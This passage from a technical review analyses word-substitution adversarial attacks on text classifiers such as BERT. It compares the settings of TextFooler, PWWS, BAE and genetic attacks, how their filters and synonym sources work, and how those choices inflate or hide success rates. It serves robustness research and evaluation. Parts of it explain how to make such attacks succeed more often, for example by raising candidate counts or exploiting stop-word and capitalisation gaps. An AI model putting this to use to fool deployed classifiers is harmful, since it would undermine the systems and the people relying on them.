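| BERT-Attack | BERT | 48 | None | TextAttack: 48 |
| BAE | BERT | 50 | None | Paper: 50 |
| CLARE | Small RoBERTa | 50 | None | Paper: no fixed count |
| Improved genetic attack | Counter-fitted vectors | 50 | 0.5 | |
| TextFooler | Counter-fitted vectors | 50 | 0.5 | Paper: 50; cosine of at least 0.7 |
| Particle swarm | HowNet | All | None | Paper: all |
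| PWWS | WordNet | All | None | Paper: all |

Most of the counts agree, and OpenAttack also uses 50 for BAE. The exceptions are CLARE, which uses a probability threshold instead of a fixed count, and the genetic attack, which uses a language model to cut the eight candidates to four.

The substitution set can be small even when the limit on candidates per word (k) is high, because the synonym source may supply few candidates. PWWS admits every WordNet candidate, but WordNet supplies only about three per word, fewer than the genetic attack's limit.

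In some papers, k counts something other than candidates. In *SemAttack*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2022) use it to count occurrences of words in text, for an attack that compares words in context. They stored BERT's vectors for about 2.2 million occurrences of 22,271 words in Wikipedia sentences. For each word under attack, they find the 700 nearest stored occurrences (k = 700) and keep each word that accounts for at least nine of them. At most 77 words could pass this test, and the average set had 4.46 words.

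### Converting between similarity limits

The genetic attack's limit is a Euclidean distance and TextFooler's is a cosine similarity. For vectors u and v, the squared distance is |u|² + |v|² − 2u·v. If both vectors have length one, this gives

d = √(2 − 2 cos) and cos = 1 − d²/2.

| Cosine similarity | Euclidean distance | Angle | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 60° | TextFooler in TextAttack; Zang and colleagues' loosened limit |
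| 0.7 | 0.77 | 46° | TextFooler's paper |
| 0.8 | 0.63 | 37° | A2T |
| 0.875 | 0.50 | 29° | Genetic attack's paper |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 26° | Yoo and colleagues' vector attacks |

Human ratings in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* favoured the strictest limit, 0.9, according to the copy of the paper's code notes on Ecosyste.ms.

Zhan and colleagues list 0.5 as the minimum similarity for both TextFooler and the genetic attack. But Alzantot and colleagues define the genetic attack's 0.5 as a maximum distance, which is a much stricter limit. Reading it as a cosine similarity doubles the permitted distance. The 0.5 listed for the improved genetic attack may have the same problem.

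The limit may have a third meaning in the version of the genetic attack that Morris and colleagues print for TextAttack. There it is named "max_mse_dist", and "mse" usually stands for mean squared error. If the program compares the squared distance with 0.5, it permits a distance of up to 0.71, or a cosine of at least 0.75.

The conversion also shows how far repeated replacement can move a word from the original. Two successive swaps, each at a cosine of 0.875, can turn the vector by 58 degrees in total, so the last word may have a cosine of only 0.53 with the first even though both swaps obeyed the limit.

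All these conversions require vectors of length one. If both vectors had length two, a distance of 0.5 would correspond to a cosine of 0.97.

### TextFooler's two limits

Jin and colleagues give TextFooler's minimum word similarity as 0.7, but TextAttack uses 0.5. TextAttack's developers wrote in a code comment that they had examined the released TextFooler program and some results, and concluded that the real minimum was 0.5.

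The published success rates are consistent with this. Morris and colleagues compared their TextAttack version of TextFooler with the original on seven combinations of model and dataset, and in five of them the two success rates were within two points of each other. On MR with BERT, for example, the original succeeded on 86.7% of texts and the TextAttack version on 88.7%. This is weak evidence, because Morris and colleagues give no results for a limit of 0.7, which might have matched the original rates just as well.

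If a word has 20 neighbours with similarity above 0.7 and 120 above 0.5, lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 would increase TextFooler's set from 20 candidates to its maximum of 50. A paper that reports using "TextFooler's settings" should therefore state the similarity threshold it used.

The TextAttack developers also found an error in TextFooler's sentence-similarity filter. The released program omits a division by π when it converts an angle into a similarity score, so its threshold of 0.5 allows angles up to 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees), which means a cosine of at least 0.88. Zhan and colleagues also list the threshold as 0.5, which would allow angles up to 60 degrees if read as a cosine.

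### Why more candidates produce more successes

Consider a text with ten replaceable words and an attack that may change only one of them. If each word has k candidates, the attack has 10k possible swaps. If each swap has an independent 1% chance of changing the label, the probability that at least one works is

1 − 0.99^(10k).

This gives about 55% at k = 8 and 99% at k = 50, even though the candidates are no better and the search method is the same.

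Real swaps are not independent. Candidates for the same word tend to have similar effects, so if neither "film" nor "picture" changes the label when it replaces "movie", "flick" probably won't either. Texts also differ in how easy they are to attack. If a review condemns a film in every sentence, there may be no single swap that changes its label, while a mixed review may have many that would.

Suppose instead that half the texts resist every swap, and each swap in the other half has a 2% chance of succeeding. The average chance per swap is still 1%.

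| k | Possible swaps | Success if all texts are alike | Success if half the texts resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 39% | 32% |
| 8 | 80 | 55% | 40% |
| 10 | 100 | 63% | 43% |
| 20 | 200 | 87% | 49% |
| 50 | 500 | 99% | 50% |

In the second case, the attack has almost reached its maximum success rate at k = 20. Further candidates mostly add ways to fool the model on texts where the attack could already succeed.

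The example also leaves out that most real attacks can combine several swaps, which makes them more likely to succeed, and that each additional neighbour is less similar to the original word. A less similar neighbour may be more likely to change the label simply because it changes the meaning.

### Measured effects of the candidate count

When Zhan and colleagues raised k from 10 to 50 against BERT on AG News, queries rose by 121% and the success rate by 19%. The 19% is almost certainly a relative increase, because elsewhere they describe a rise from 52.34% to 82.04% as 56.74%, which is the relative change. A success rate of 50% would therefore become 59.5%, not 69%.

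Between the same two values of k, the toy case gives a rise of 57% if all texts are alike and 15% if half of them resist. The second figure is closer, but the toy case uses arbitrary numbers, so the match means little.

The 19% also seems to be an average over six candidate sources, including WordNet and HowNet, for which raising k made little difference. If it made no difference for those two and all six sources started at similar rates, the average increase for the other four, counter-fitted vectors and the three language models, would be about 28%.

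Raising k produced 19% more successes but took 121% more queries, or about 86% more queries per success. Zhan and colleagues therefore warn against raising k without considering the extra queries, and chose k = 20 for both of their standard search spaces, including the one meant for high success rates.

Their automatic quality measures improved slightly as k rose. The number of changed words fell by 15% and the number of added grammar errors by 5.3%, while sentence similarity rose by 0.94%. But Jin and colleagues warn that the replacements themselves may be less similar to the original words, and the validity rate fell when Zang and colleagues loosened the limits on their vectors.

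Wang and colleagues also varied the size of their substitution sets in English and Chinese. Larger sets gave higher success rates in both languages. As the sets grew, the perplexity of the altered texts fell in English and stayed about the same in Chinese.

Their main experiment shows that the type of candidate can matter more than the number. It used white-box attacks, which can inspect the victim model's parameters, against BERT models that classify SNLI sentence pairs or predict the star ratings of Yelp reviews, from one to five.

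| Candidates | Average number per word | Success on Yelp | Success on SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspellings | 5.03 | 42.4% | 21.2% |
| WordNet | 2.38 | 84.6% | 53.8% |
| Neighbours in context | 4.46 | 91.3% | 90.2% |
| All three | 11.87 | 97.6% | 92.6% |

WordNet supplied fewer than half as many candidates as the misspellings, but its success rate was at least about twice as high. Combining the three sets gave a success rate 6.3 points higher than the best single set on Yelp and 2.4 points higher on SNLI.

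The larger set did not always help when Wang and colleagues prepared the texts on a copy of the victim model, trained to imitate its answers. For BERT on Yelp, the success rate was 68.4% with neighbours in context and 67.5% with all three sets. This kind of attack selects swaps that fool the copy, and some of the extra swaps may not fool the original.

BERT-Attack, which queries the victim model directly, succeeded on 95.4% of the same reviews. Wang and colleagues attribute its lead mainly to the number of candidates, since it used 48 per word and their attack used 11.87. But the two attacks also had different access to the victim model, so we cannot tell from this comparison how much of the gap comes from the number of candidates. Against an LSTM on Yelp, their attack succeeded more often than BERT-Attack (74.1% to 65.0%) despite using fewer candidates, but it changed 30.6% of the words,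 compared with 2.2% for BERT-Attack.

A larger synonym set also can't do much to raise the success rate of an attack that already succeeds on nearly every text. TextAttack's version of the particle-swarm attack merges three HowNet lists that the original used separately for different datasets, and it has no cap on the share of changed words. Morris and colleagues attribute its slightly higher success to the extra synonyms. On the two film-review datasets, the original attack's success rates were already between 91.2% and 100%, and TextAttack's were at most 2.7 points higher. On SNLI, the rate against BERT rose from 78.9% to 91.8%, but TextAttack's version counts any wrong label as a success, while the original required a particular one.

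### Measured effects of the word-similarity limit

Zhan and colleagues found that every similarity limit they tested, from 0.5 to 0.95, lowered the success rate compared with no limit, but they show the size of the drop only in graphs.

Less expectedly, the limit consistently increased the number of grammar errors. On MR and SST-2 with the plain greedy search, it could also raise perplexity, increase the number of changed words and make the altered text less similar to the original.

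One possible reason is that a word's closest neighbours include its other inflections. A strict limit keeps "films" as a substitute for "film" but rejects "picture", which would fit the grammar. Another is that a smaller set of candidates forces the attack to change more words, and each change can add an error. A strict limit may therefore make each replacement closer in meaning without improving the finished text.

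The limit can also miss some words. Morris and colleagues turn on an option called "include_unknown_words" in their settings for TextFooler and the genetic attack. It presumably lets a replacement pass if either word has no vector. This matters little when the candidates come from the same vectors the limit uses, but a limit added to a HowNet or BERT attack would leave some candidates unchecked.

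### How k can make a search method look better

The improved genetic attack is supposed to have a better search method than the original, but Zhan and colleagues point out that it also raises k, the number of candidates per word, from 8 to 50. Comparing the two attacks at their usual settings therefore measures the effect of the 42 extra candidates as well as the change in search method, so the whole difference can't be credited to the search.

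The other main change, which lets the attack replace the same word more than once, also adds texts to the search space, whatever search method the attack uses. TextAttack treats a ban on changing the same word twice as a filter, and applies it in its version of the original attack.

Zhan and colleagues ran three genetic attacks, first with each attack's usual settings and then in two shared search spaces, both with k = 20. The HowNet space has a strict sentence-similarity filter, and the RoBERTa space has no filters. The table gives success rates against BERT.

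| Dataset and search space | Original | Faster | Improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR, usual settings | 52.4% | 43.1% | 78.3% |
| MR, shared HowNet space | 32.6% | 51.9% | 49.9% |
| MR, shared RoBERTa space | 74.9% | 92.6% | 95.9% |
| AG News, usual settings | 26.0% | 16.5% | 33.0% |
| AG News, shared HowNet space | 14.8% | 20.9% | 21.1% |
| AG News, shared RoBERTa space | 37.2% | 41.8% | 50.2% |

On MR, the improved attack leads the original by 25.9 points with the usual settings, but by 17.4 when both use the HowNet space and 21.0 when both use the RoBERTa space. On AG News, the lead falls slightly in one of these shared spaces and nearly doubles in the other. Taken at face value, these results suggest that most of the improvement comes from the search.

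The faster attack's results cast doubt on that reading. In TextAttack, it uses the same genetic search as the original, with the same population size and number of rounds, differing mainly in the language-model filter. If Zhan and colleagues used similar versions, the two attacks should have performed about equally in a shared search space. But on MR, the faster attack leads by 19.4 points with HowNet and 17.7 with RoBERTa. This may be because the original attack kept its language-model filter, which admits only four candidates per word. It would then have searched a smaller space than the others, even though k was nominally 20.

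In this comparison, the search space accounts for most of the improved attack's apparent advantage over the faster attack, so the faster attack may be the better baseline. On MR, the improved attack leads by 35.2 points with the usual settings, but trails by 2.0 points in the HowNet space and leads by only 3.3 in the RoBERTa space. On AG News, its lead falls from 16.5 points to 0.2 in the HowNet space and 8.4 in the RoBERTa space.

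Neither comparison isolates the effect of k, because the shared spaces also change the candidate source and the filters. Zhan and colleagues also cut the population size from the original attack's 60 to 10 and the number of rounds from 20 to 10, which may have affected the three attacks differently. A direct test would run the original and improved searches at both k = 8 and k = 50, with the same vectors, filters and number of queries.

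## Filtering by part of speech and leaving stop words alone

The candidate count and the word-similarity limit don't account for grammar. A close neighbour of "faces" may be "face", which needs a different verb. Many attacks therefore also require a replacement to have the same part of speech as the original word, and leave stop words unchanged.

Zhan and colleagues list 11 attacks. All 11 have a stop-word rule, and three (TextFooler, BAE and A2T) also use a part-of-speech filter. For PWWS, at least, the stop-word rule comes from TextAttack's version of the attack.

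### How the part-of-speech filter works

A tagger is a program that labels each word in a text as a noun, verb, adjective and so on. The filter in TextAttack, which its developers adapted from TextFooler's program, checks each swap in four steps:

1. Take the original word with up to four words before it and three after it.
2. Run the tagger on this fragment and note the original word's label.
3. Put the candidate in the original word's place, run the tagger again and note the candidate's label.
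4. Keep the candidate if the two labels are compatible, which normally means identical.

Suppose an attack replaces "movie" with "film" in "The acting in this movie is very poor", and the tagger reads the whole sentence. "Film" can be a noun or a verb, but after "this" the tagger should label it a noun, so it passes the filter. A filter could instead tag each candidate alone, which is quicker because it needs only one stored label per word. But "film" would then have the same label in every sentence, and that label would sometimes be wrong.

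A part-of-speech filter that tags the candidate inside the sentence can accept a bad substitute because the surrounding words affect the tag. Jin and colleagues report that TextFooler, run without its sentence-similarity filter, changed "faces are very expressive" to "faces are very diction". If the part-of-speech filter was still on, it should have rejected "diction", a noun, as a replacement for an adjective. The tagger may have labelled "diction" an adjective because it followed "are very".

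By default, TextAttack's program also takes the neighbouring words from the original text, even after the attack has changed some of them, so it doesn't check whether two swaps fit together. It finds the candidate's label by searching the fragment for the first word with the same spelling. If an attack changes "They film the movie" to "They film the film", the program compares the label of "movie" with that of the first "film", which is a verb.

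### Nouns, verbs and coarse labels

According to Jin and colleagues' paper, TextFooler keeps only candidates with the same part of speech as the original word, but the released program also lets nouns and verbs replace each other. When a user asked about this on GitHub, someone, apparently the program's author, replied that there had been no time to design a finer rule before the experiments. The person added that a strict match would reject some good swaps, such as a noun replaced by a verb form ending in "-ing". For instance, "the actor's performance" could become "the actor's acting", and a tagger might label "acting" a verb.

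TextAttack's version of TextFooler keeps this exemption, which is also the default for the library's part-of-speech filter. An attack that uses the default can therefore try more substitutions than "same part of speech" implies. Someone who rebuilt TextFooler from the paper alone would have fewer substitutions to try and probably get a lower success rate.

The labels are also coarse. TextAttack's default set has only 12, and "makes", "made" and "making" are all labelled as verbs, so the filter would allow "The director makes a mess of it" to become "The director making a mess of it". Singular and plural nouns share a label too. In Jin and colleagues' examples, "faces are" becomes "face are", and "The boys are in band uniforms" becomes "The boys are in band garment".

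Finer part-of-speech labels would reject these swaps, but they would also reject some good ones. For example, they would reject changing "I love old films" to "I love old cinema" because "films" is plural and "cinema" is singular.

Tagger errors also remove good candidates. In "The film was boring", a tagger could take "boring" for a verb, as in "boring a hole", and the filter would then reject the adjective "dull". The filter can reject a good swap even when the tags are correct. "A comedy film" and "a comic film" mean nearly the same thing, but "comedy" is a noun and "comic" is an adjective.

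### Protecting stop words and banning them as replacements

An attack can protect the stop words in the original text, ban stop words as replacements, or do both. TextAttack's stop-word filter only protects those in the original text, by letting the attack change only the positions whose words are not on its list. BERT-Attack also removes stop words from the candidates BERT proposes.

Banning stop words as substitutes matters most for masked language models, which often rank stop words highly. Leaving the original text's stop words unchanged does not exclude candidates such as "my" and "the" for "Private" in a headline about spaceflight, because "Private" is not a stop word. A part-of-speech filter should exclude most such candidates.

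Matching part of speech and leaving stop words alone can each prevent a swap from reversing a sentiment label. "The film is not good" is negative, but replacing "not" with "very" makes it positive, so a classifier should change its answer. Protecting "not" prevents this swap, but matching part of speech doesn't, because NLTK's tagger normally labels both words as adverbs.

An attack could also change "The film is really good" to "The film is not good". If "really" is not on the stop-word list, a rule that leaves stop words unchanged does not prevent this, but a ban on using stop words as replacements would exclude "not".

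### What the NLTK, spaCy and TextFooler lists contain

The stop-word lists used in attacks come from text analysis, where people delete common words because they carry little information. Stack Abuse's *Removing Stop Words from Strings in Python*, a programming tutorial, explains how to take "not" off NLTK's list so that it isn't deleted. An attack leaves the words on the list unchanged, so "not" has to be on the list to be protected from substitution.

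The lists also differ greatly. In *Stop Word Lists in Free Open-source Software Packages*, Nothman, Qin and Yurchak (2018) compared 52 English lists containing 2,066 different words, only 64 of which appeared in more than 80% of the lists. They traced spaCy's list to one from a research group in Glasgow, but found no documentation of how that group built it. Jin and colleagues derived TextFooler's list from those of NLTK and spaCy.

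| Words | NLTK | spaCy | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| no, nor, not | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| never, nothing | No | Yes | Yes |
| n't, as a separate piece | No | Yes, since about 2018 | No |
| of, in, with, against | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| without, across, behind | No | Yes | Yes |
| has, does, very | Yes | Yes | No |
| really | No | Yes | No |
| empty | No | Yes | Yes |
| Capitalised forms, such as Not | No | No | No |

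The gaps in NLTK's list matter most, because Zhan and colleagues name NLTK as the stop-word source for ten of their 11 attacks. An attack that protects only the words on that list may change "never boring" to "always boring", or "a film without charm" to "a film with charm". Banning the listed words as replacements would prevent only the second change, because the list includes "with" but not "always".

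TextFooler's stop word list protects more negations but leaves out "has" and "does". An attack could therefore change "The plot has collapsed" to "The plot possesses collapsed", and the part-of-speech filter would allow it because both words are verbs. The list does include "empty", so TextFooler cannot change "an empty film" to "a hollow film" to test whether a classifier treats them alike.

Stop-word filters can also miss capitalized words. Every word in NLTK's list is in lower case, as the programming-book publisher Packt points out. TextFooler's list is too, and TextAttack compares spellings exactly, so it protects "not" but allows "Not" to be replaced. In a review that begins "Not worth the money", an attack could replace "Not" with "Well" and reverse the verdict. Ignoring capitals would protect "Not" but could also protect the wrong words. For example, Snowball's *An English stop word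 list* warns that "us" could be the United States.

Stop-word lists can also fail to protect contractions. Some programs split "doesn't" into "does" and "n't", and Nothman and colleagues found "n't" in only one of the 52 lists, though spaCy had since added it. Jia and colleagues' altered film reviews contain text split this way, such as "I ca n't wait". Neither NLTK's list nor TextFooler's would protect the negation in such text.

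### Measured effects

Zhan and colleagues show the sizes of both filters' effects only in graphs, but they describe the directions in words.

| Measure | Part-of-speech filter | Protecting stop words |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Lower | Generally lower |
| Rise in perplexity | Smaller | Smaller in most cases |
| New grammar errors | More | Fewer in most cases |
| Words changed | Slightly more in most cases | Fewer in most cases |
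| Sentence similarity | Slightly lower in most cases | No general effect described |

Protecting stop words harmed the quality measures only very slightly even in the worst case, which was SST-2 with the plain greedy search. The choice between the NLTK, spaCy and TextFooler lists made little difference, though NLTK's did slightly better in most cases.

The small difference between the lists makes sense because all three protect most of the very common words, but it does not show that they preserve the correct label equally well. Replacing "never" with "always" reverses a statement but may not add a grammar error or raise perplexity, so only human labels could reveal this difference between the lists.

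Zhan and colleagues used no part-of-speech filter in either of their standard search spaces. In the HowNet space, attacks cannot replace NLTK's stop words. The RoBERTa space has no such restriction, so an attack may be able to replace "not" with "very". TextFooler's search succeeded on 96.4% of MR sentences in the RoBERTa space, but some of those successes may have changed the sentence's correct label.

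The candidate source may affect grammar more than either filter does. With its usual settings, which include both filters, TextFooler added an average of 1.195 detected grammar errors per text on AG News. When it used the RoBERTa space and neither filter, the altered texts had slightly fewer errors than the originals. The same change reduced BAE's average from 1.155 to 0.111. Because the candidates and filters changed together, these figures do not isolate the effect of dropping the filters, but they show that an attack without a grammatical filter can add few detectable errors if its candidates suit the context.

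Other papers often adopt these filters without testing them. Jin and colleagues tested the effects of TextFooler's word ranking and sentence-similarity filter, but not of its part-of-speech filter or stop-word list. *SEP-Attack* (2026) replaces only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. This rule excludes most stop words, though the attack could still replace "not" if the tagger labels it an adverb. The paper's ablation study tests the weighting of the stand-in models and the selection of the final texts, but not this rule.

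TextAttack's *On Quality of Generated Adversarial Examples and How to Set Attack Contraints* summarises an evaluation of TextFooler and the genetic attack in which 38% of the changes introduced grammar errors. Of the two attacks, only TextFooler filters by part of speech, so the combined figure doesn't measure how many errors the filter prevents.

### Why a grammar filter might add grammar errors

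Zhan and colleagues do not explain why requiring the same part of speech increases the number of detected errors. At least two reasons are plausible, but neither has direct experimental support here.

One possible explanation for the rise in errors is that the filter removes candidates that would have changed the label quickly, so the attack has to change more words. If an unfiltered attack changes two words, each with a 10% chance of adding an error, it adds 0.20 errors on average. If the filter lowers the chance to 8% but the attack has to change three words, the average rises to 0.24. But the filter usually increased the number of changed words only slightly, so this may explain only a small part of the rise.

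The other possible reason is that the filter removes errors that the grammar checker tends to miss and leaves errors it detects. Zhan and colleagues counted errors with LanguageTool, an automatic checker. "Face are" breaks a simple agreement rule, which a checker can easily test. "Very diction" is just as wrong, but a checker without a suitable rule would miss it. A filter that replaced some errors like "very diction" with errors like "face are" could lower perplexity and raise the error count at the same time, the pattern Zhan and colleagues found.

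Researchers could test both explanations by counting errors per changed word and sorting them by type. If the first is right, errors per changed word should stay the same or fall when the filter is on. If the second is right, agreement errors should become more common and words with the wrong part of speech less common.

### When the filters correct a success rate and when they hide a weakness

A part-of-speech filter makes a success rate more credible when it removes swaps that leave a sentence ungrammatical. A classifier's mistake on "faces are very diction" is weak evidence of how it handles normal English. But a classifier that changes its answer when "boring" becomes "dull" has a real weakness, and a filter that rejects "dull" because of a tagging error will hide it. Strict part-of-speech matching can also hide failures on good swaps between word classes, such as "comedy film" to "comic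 film".

Protecting stop words similarly corrects an inflated rate by blocking substitutions that reverse negations or break the grammar, but it hides a weakness when the protected word has a good substitute. "The film is slow but rewarding" means almost the same as "The film is slow yet rewarding", so a sentiment classifier should give both the same label. An attack that protects "but" never tests whether it does. NLTK's list also blocks the change from "very good" to "really good", which TextFooler's list allows.

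A drop in the success rate does not show which of these effects a filter has. To find out, researchers could run the attack with and without the filter, then ask people to label the texts that succeed only without it and judge whether they read naturally. If readers still give most of those texts their original label and find them natural, the filter is hiding weaknesses. If they choose the classifier's new label or reject the sentences as bad English, the unfiltered rate was inflated.

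## Why the sets contain related words that are not synonyms

A replacement can pass every grammar filter and still change a text's meaning. For example, "bike" is a noun, like "car", and can replace it grammatically in most sentences. Candidate sources supply many words like this because they group words by looser relations than synonymy, or because they don't account for which sense of a word the sentence uses.

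### The kinds of related word

Arefyev and colleagues give the example "My daughter purchased a new car". Replacing "car" with "automobile", "motor vehicle" or "bike" keeps the sentence grammatical, but only "automobile" is a synonym. The table uses the same sentence to illustrate the main relations between words.

| Relation | Swap | Effect on the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym | car → automobile | Same meaning |
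| Broader term | car → vehicle | Still true, but less specific |
| Narrower term | car → convertible | May be false |
| Same category | car → bike | Describes a different purchase |
| Antonym | new → old | Reverses the description |
| Inflected form | car → cars | Ungrammatical after "a" |
| Shared topic | car → petrol | Makes little sense |

Few of these swaps would change the correct label in a sentiment test, but they can on SNLI, where the model compares two sentences. For example, "A girl is riding a bus" implies "A girl is in a vehicle". If an attack replaces "vehicle" with the narrower term "car", the second sentence contradicts the first, so a classifier is right to change its answer.

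### Similarity and relatedness

Two sets of human ratings show the difference between words that are similar in meaning and words that are merely related. For WordSim-353, people scored pairs of words from 0 (totally unrelated) to 10 (very closely related) and were told to treat antonyms as similar. "Coffee" and "cup" scored 6.8, and "movie" and "theater" scored 7.7. In *SimLex-999*, Hill, Reichart and Korhonen (2014) object that WordSim-353 rates "coffee" and "cup" above "car" and "train", even though coffee and a cup have almost nothing in common.

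SimLex-999 measures only similarity. Its instructions give "cup" and "mug" as an example of synonyms, and "car" and "tyre" as an example of words that are related but not similar. Of its 999 pairs, 900 come from an experiment in which people wrote down the first related word that came to mind. Nearly all the pairs are therefore associated to some degree, so word vectors that detect only association will score badly.

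All the vector models that Hill and colleagues tested captured association better than similarity. Association and similarity overlap, which helps explain why lists of neighbours contain any synonyms. Across about 72,000 associated pairs, the strength of association correlated with closeness in WordNet at 0.65. But more than 10% of the pairs, such as "refrigerator" and "food", were far apart in WordNet.

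Changing how the vectors are trained helps only partly. Hill and colleagues found that models did better on similarity when trained on grammatical relations between words instead of plain running text. They found no evidence that counting only words that occur very close together helps, although this is often suggested.

A high similarity rating doesn't make two words interchangeable. The SimLex-999 instructions describe "frog" and "toad" as near-synonyms, but replacing "toad" with "frog" in a news story about an endangered toad would make the story wrong.

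### How each source lets them in

The words in a WordNet synset are synonyms, so most of WordNet's errors come from pooling the synsets of different senses. In the review "I highly recommend it", "recommend" means "express a good opinion of", and the synset for that sense contains only one other word, "commend". Its synset for the sense "push for something" contains "urge" and "advocate". Chiang and Lee use this example to show how an attack that pools the two synsets could produce "I highly urge it".

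PWWS makes similar mistakes in practice. In a news story about a poisoned politician, it replaced "blood" with "lineage" where a scientist "analyzed his blood". In another story, it changed "A company" to "amp company", because "A" is also an abbreviation of "ampere".

HowNet's errors come from sememes that mark only a category. For "pie" in "She breaks the pie dish", HowNet's candidates include "cheese", "popcorn", "ham", "cream", "cake", "pizza" and "chocolate", none of which is a synonym of "pie". *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* describes many of HowNet's candidates for this word as appropriate, which is reasonable if the only aim is to preserve the sentiment label, since "popcorn" is no more positive than "pie".

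Counter-fitted vectors produced "tart", "pizza", "apple", "shoemaker", "cake" and "cheesecake" for the same word. "Shoemaker" probably appears because of "cobbler", which can mean a fruit pie or someone who mends shoes. Each word has a single vector for all its senses, so "cobbler" can bring words related to pies close to words related to shoemakers.

Counter-fitting directly adjusts only the word pairs in its lists of synonyms and antonyms. *Getting Synonym Candidates from Raw Data in the English Lexical Substitution Task* (McCarthy, Keller and Navigli, 2010) explains that comparing the contexts in which words appear finds narrower terms and words on the same topic, as well as synonyms. Counter-fitting's lists do not cover these other relations.

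The synonym lists can also introduce errors. For "Team" in Chiang and Lee's spaceflight headline, the 30 nearest counter-fitted neighbours include "machine", "equipment", "appliance" and "computer". People seldom write about teams and appliances in similar ways, so shared contexts probably don't explain these neighbours. They may come from the paraphrase database PPDB, whose compilers looked for English expressions with the same foreign translation. The Spanish word "equipo" can mean a team, equipment or a computer. The neighbours of "Sets" include "game", "gambling" and the French word "jeu", which can mean a game or a set of things.

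Masked language models predict words that fit the sentence. *A Comparative Study of Lexical Substitution Approaches based on Neural Language Models* found that most of the substitutes language models produced for nouns were either synonyms or members of the same category, including distant ones. *Multilingual Substitution-based Word Sense Induction* (2024) gives "onion" and "garlic" as an example of close members of a category, and "onion" and "apple" as an example of more distant ones.

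Some methods of querying a language model also produce words that occur near the original but could not replace it. *Multilingual Substitution-based Word Sense Induction* gives "blood" and "animal" as substitutes for "cell". These words help distinguish a blood cell from a prison cell, which was the study's purpose, but an attack that used them would produce nonsense.

### What Chiang and Lee counted

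Chiang and Lee measured how often these errors occur. They used a published collection of attacks on a BERT classifier of AG News stories, in which PWWS had succeeded on 4,140 texts and TextFooler on 5,885. For each word that an attack had changed, they sorted the possible replacements as follows:

1. Use NLTK to decide which WordNet sense the original word has in its sentence.
2. List the word's inflected and derived forms, such as "recommends" and "recommendation".
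3. Take the remaining words in the synset for the chosen sense. These are the matched-sense synonyms.
4. Take the remaining words in the original word's other synsets. These are synonyms in the wrong sense.
5. Look up the word's antonyms in any sense.
6. Put everything else in a class called "others".

PWWS swapped 26,600 words. Chiang and Lee report that 20.2% of the replacements were synonyms in the right sense, 75.4% were synonyms in the wrong sense and about 3.8% were inflected or derived forms. Their appendix sorts the same number of swaps slightly differently, but the wrong-sense share is still 73.2%, with 16.2% in the right sense and 6.7% in "others". It gives similar shares for attacks on three other classifiers, including an LSTM.

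These figures describe the swaps PWWS chose, which may differ from WordNet's full lists. PWWS picks the candidate that most lowers the probability of the correct label, so it may favour words in the wrong sense.

Chiang and Lee examined candidates from the other sources. For each word that TextFooler had changed, they collected 30 candidates each from counter-fitted vectors, BERT with the original word hidden, and BERT with the original word visible. The table shows how many of the 30 fell into each class on average.

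| Class | Counter-fitted vectors | BERT, word hidden | BERT, word visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched-sense synonyms | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Synonyms in the wrong sense | 1.01 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Antonyms | 0 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Inflected or derived forms | 1.55 | 0.57 | 1.19 |
| Others | 27.22 | 28.93 | 27.99 |

At these rates, an attack would find one matched-sense synonym for every four or five words it looked up in the vectors, and one for every 12 or 13 with BERT's mask prediction. Chiang and Lee did not test HowNet, so there are no comparable figures for its candidates.

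Their appendix also sorts the swaps that other attacks made against the same classifier.

| Attack | Swaps | Right sense | Wrong sense | Inflected or derived | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 49,510 | 0.8% | 3.3% | 5.0% | 90.9% |
| BAE | 2,380 | 0.9% | 1.6% | 7.7% | 89.4% |
| TextFooler with stricter filters | 1,227 | 4.3% | 9.6% | 43.2% | 42.9% |

Of the 30 raw candidates from the vectors, 0.7% were synonyms in the right sense and 90.7% were "others". TextFooler's swaps had almost the same make-up, so its usual filters and search did little to raise the share of synonyms. The stricter version that Morris and colleagues designed used a larger share of synonyms, but it also replaced many words with other forms of the same word.

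### Whether the sense labels are reliable

The split between right and wrong senses depends on a program that can itself pick the wrong sense, and Chiang and Lee do not report its accuracy. NLTK's built-in method is a version of the Lesk algorithm, which picks the sense whose dictionary definition shares the most words with the sentence. The two definitions of "recommend" quoted above share no words with "I highly recommend it", so the method would have no basis for choosing between them.

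Mistakes of this kind can make an attack look worse than it is. Suppose a word has five senses with one synonym each, and half of an attack's swaps use the right sense. If the program identifies the sense correctly half the time and otherwise picks one of the other four at random, it will count 31% of the swaps as correct. If it always picks one of the five senses at random, it will count 20% as correct, however good the swaps are.

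Chiang and Lee's figures suggest that wrong sense labels may be a serious problem. Of the synonyms among the 30 candidates, about 18% were labelled as having the right sense with counter-fitted vectors, 18% with BERT's mask prediction and 19% with reconstruction. BERT's share should be larger than the vectors' because only BERT's candidates depend on the sentence. One explanation for the similar shares is that many of the labels are wrong.

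The printed examples still support the general finding about PWWS. Chiang and Lee printed the first and last PWWS texts in the collection to avoid choosing examples that suited their argument. All six swaps in these texts use the wrong sense, including "world" to "cosmos" in "Around the world". Six swaps are too few to confirm the 75.4% figure, but they show that the problem isn't only a product of the sense labels.

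### Whether "others" means "wrong"

Chiang and Lee argue that replacing a word with one that is not among its WordNet synonyms is unlikely to preserve the meaning. They describe the "others" class as mostly unrelated words, but acknowledge that they did not ask people to rate it. The lack of ratings is the most important gap in the study, because the class contains more than 90% of the candidates from vectors and BERT.

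Some of these words are good substitutes. WordNet does not list "group" as a synonym of "team", but "Second Private Group Sets Launch Date" would be a good headline. But of the 30 counter-fitted neighbours of "Team", only "group" and "squad" clearly fit.

A list of 30 candidates would also contain few WordNet synonyms even if its source were excellent. Zang and colleagues found an average of about three WordNet synonyms per word on their datasets, with all senses pooled. If AG News is similar, a list that contained all of them would still have about 27 other words. The counter-fitted lists contained 1.23 synonyms on average, which is about 4% of the 30 candidates but about 40% of the estimated three synonyms available.

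Research on lexical substitution gives a way to check whether WordNet is too strict. For *What Substitutes Tell Us* (2014), Kremer, Erk and colleagues asked people to replace 15,629 words in news and fiction. At least six people saw each word in its sentence and suggested replacements that "would not change the meaning". They could use a more general term if they had trouble finding a substitute.

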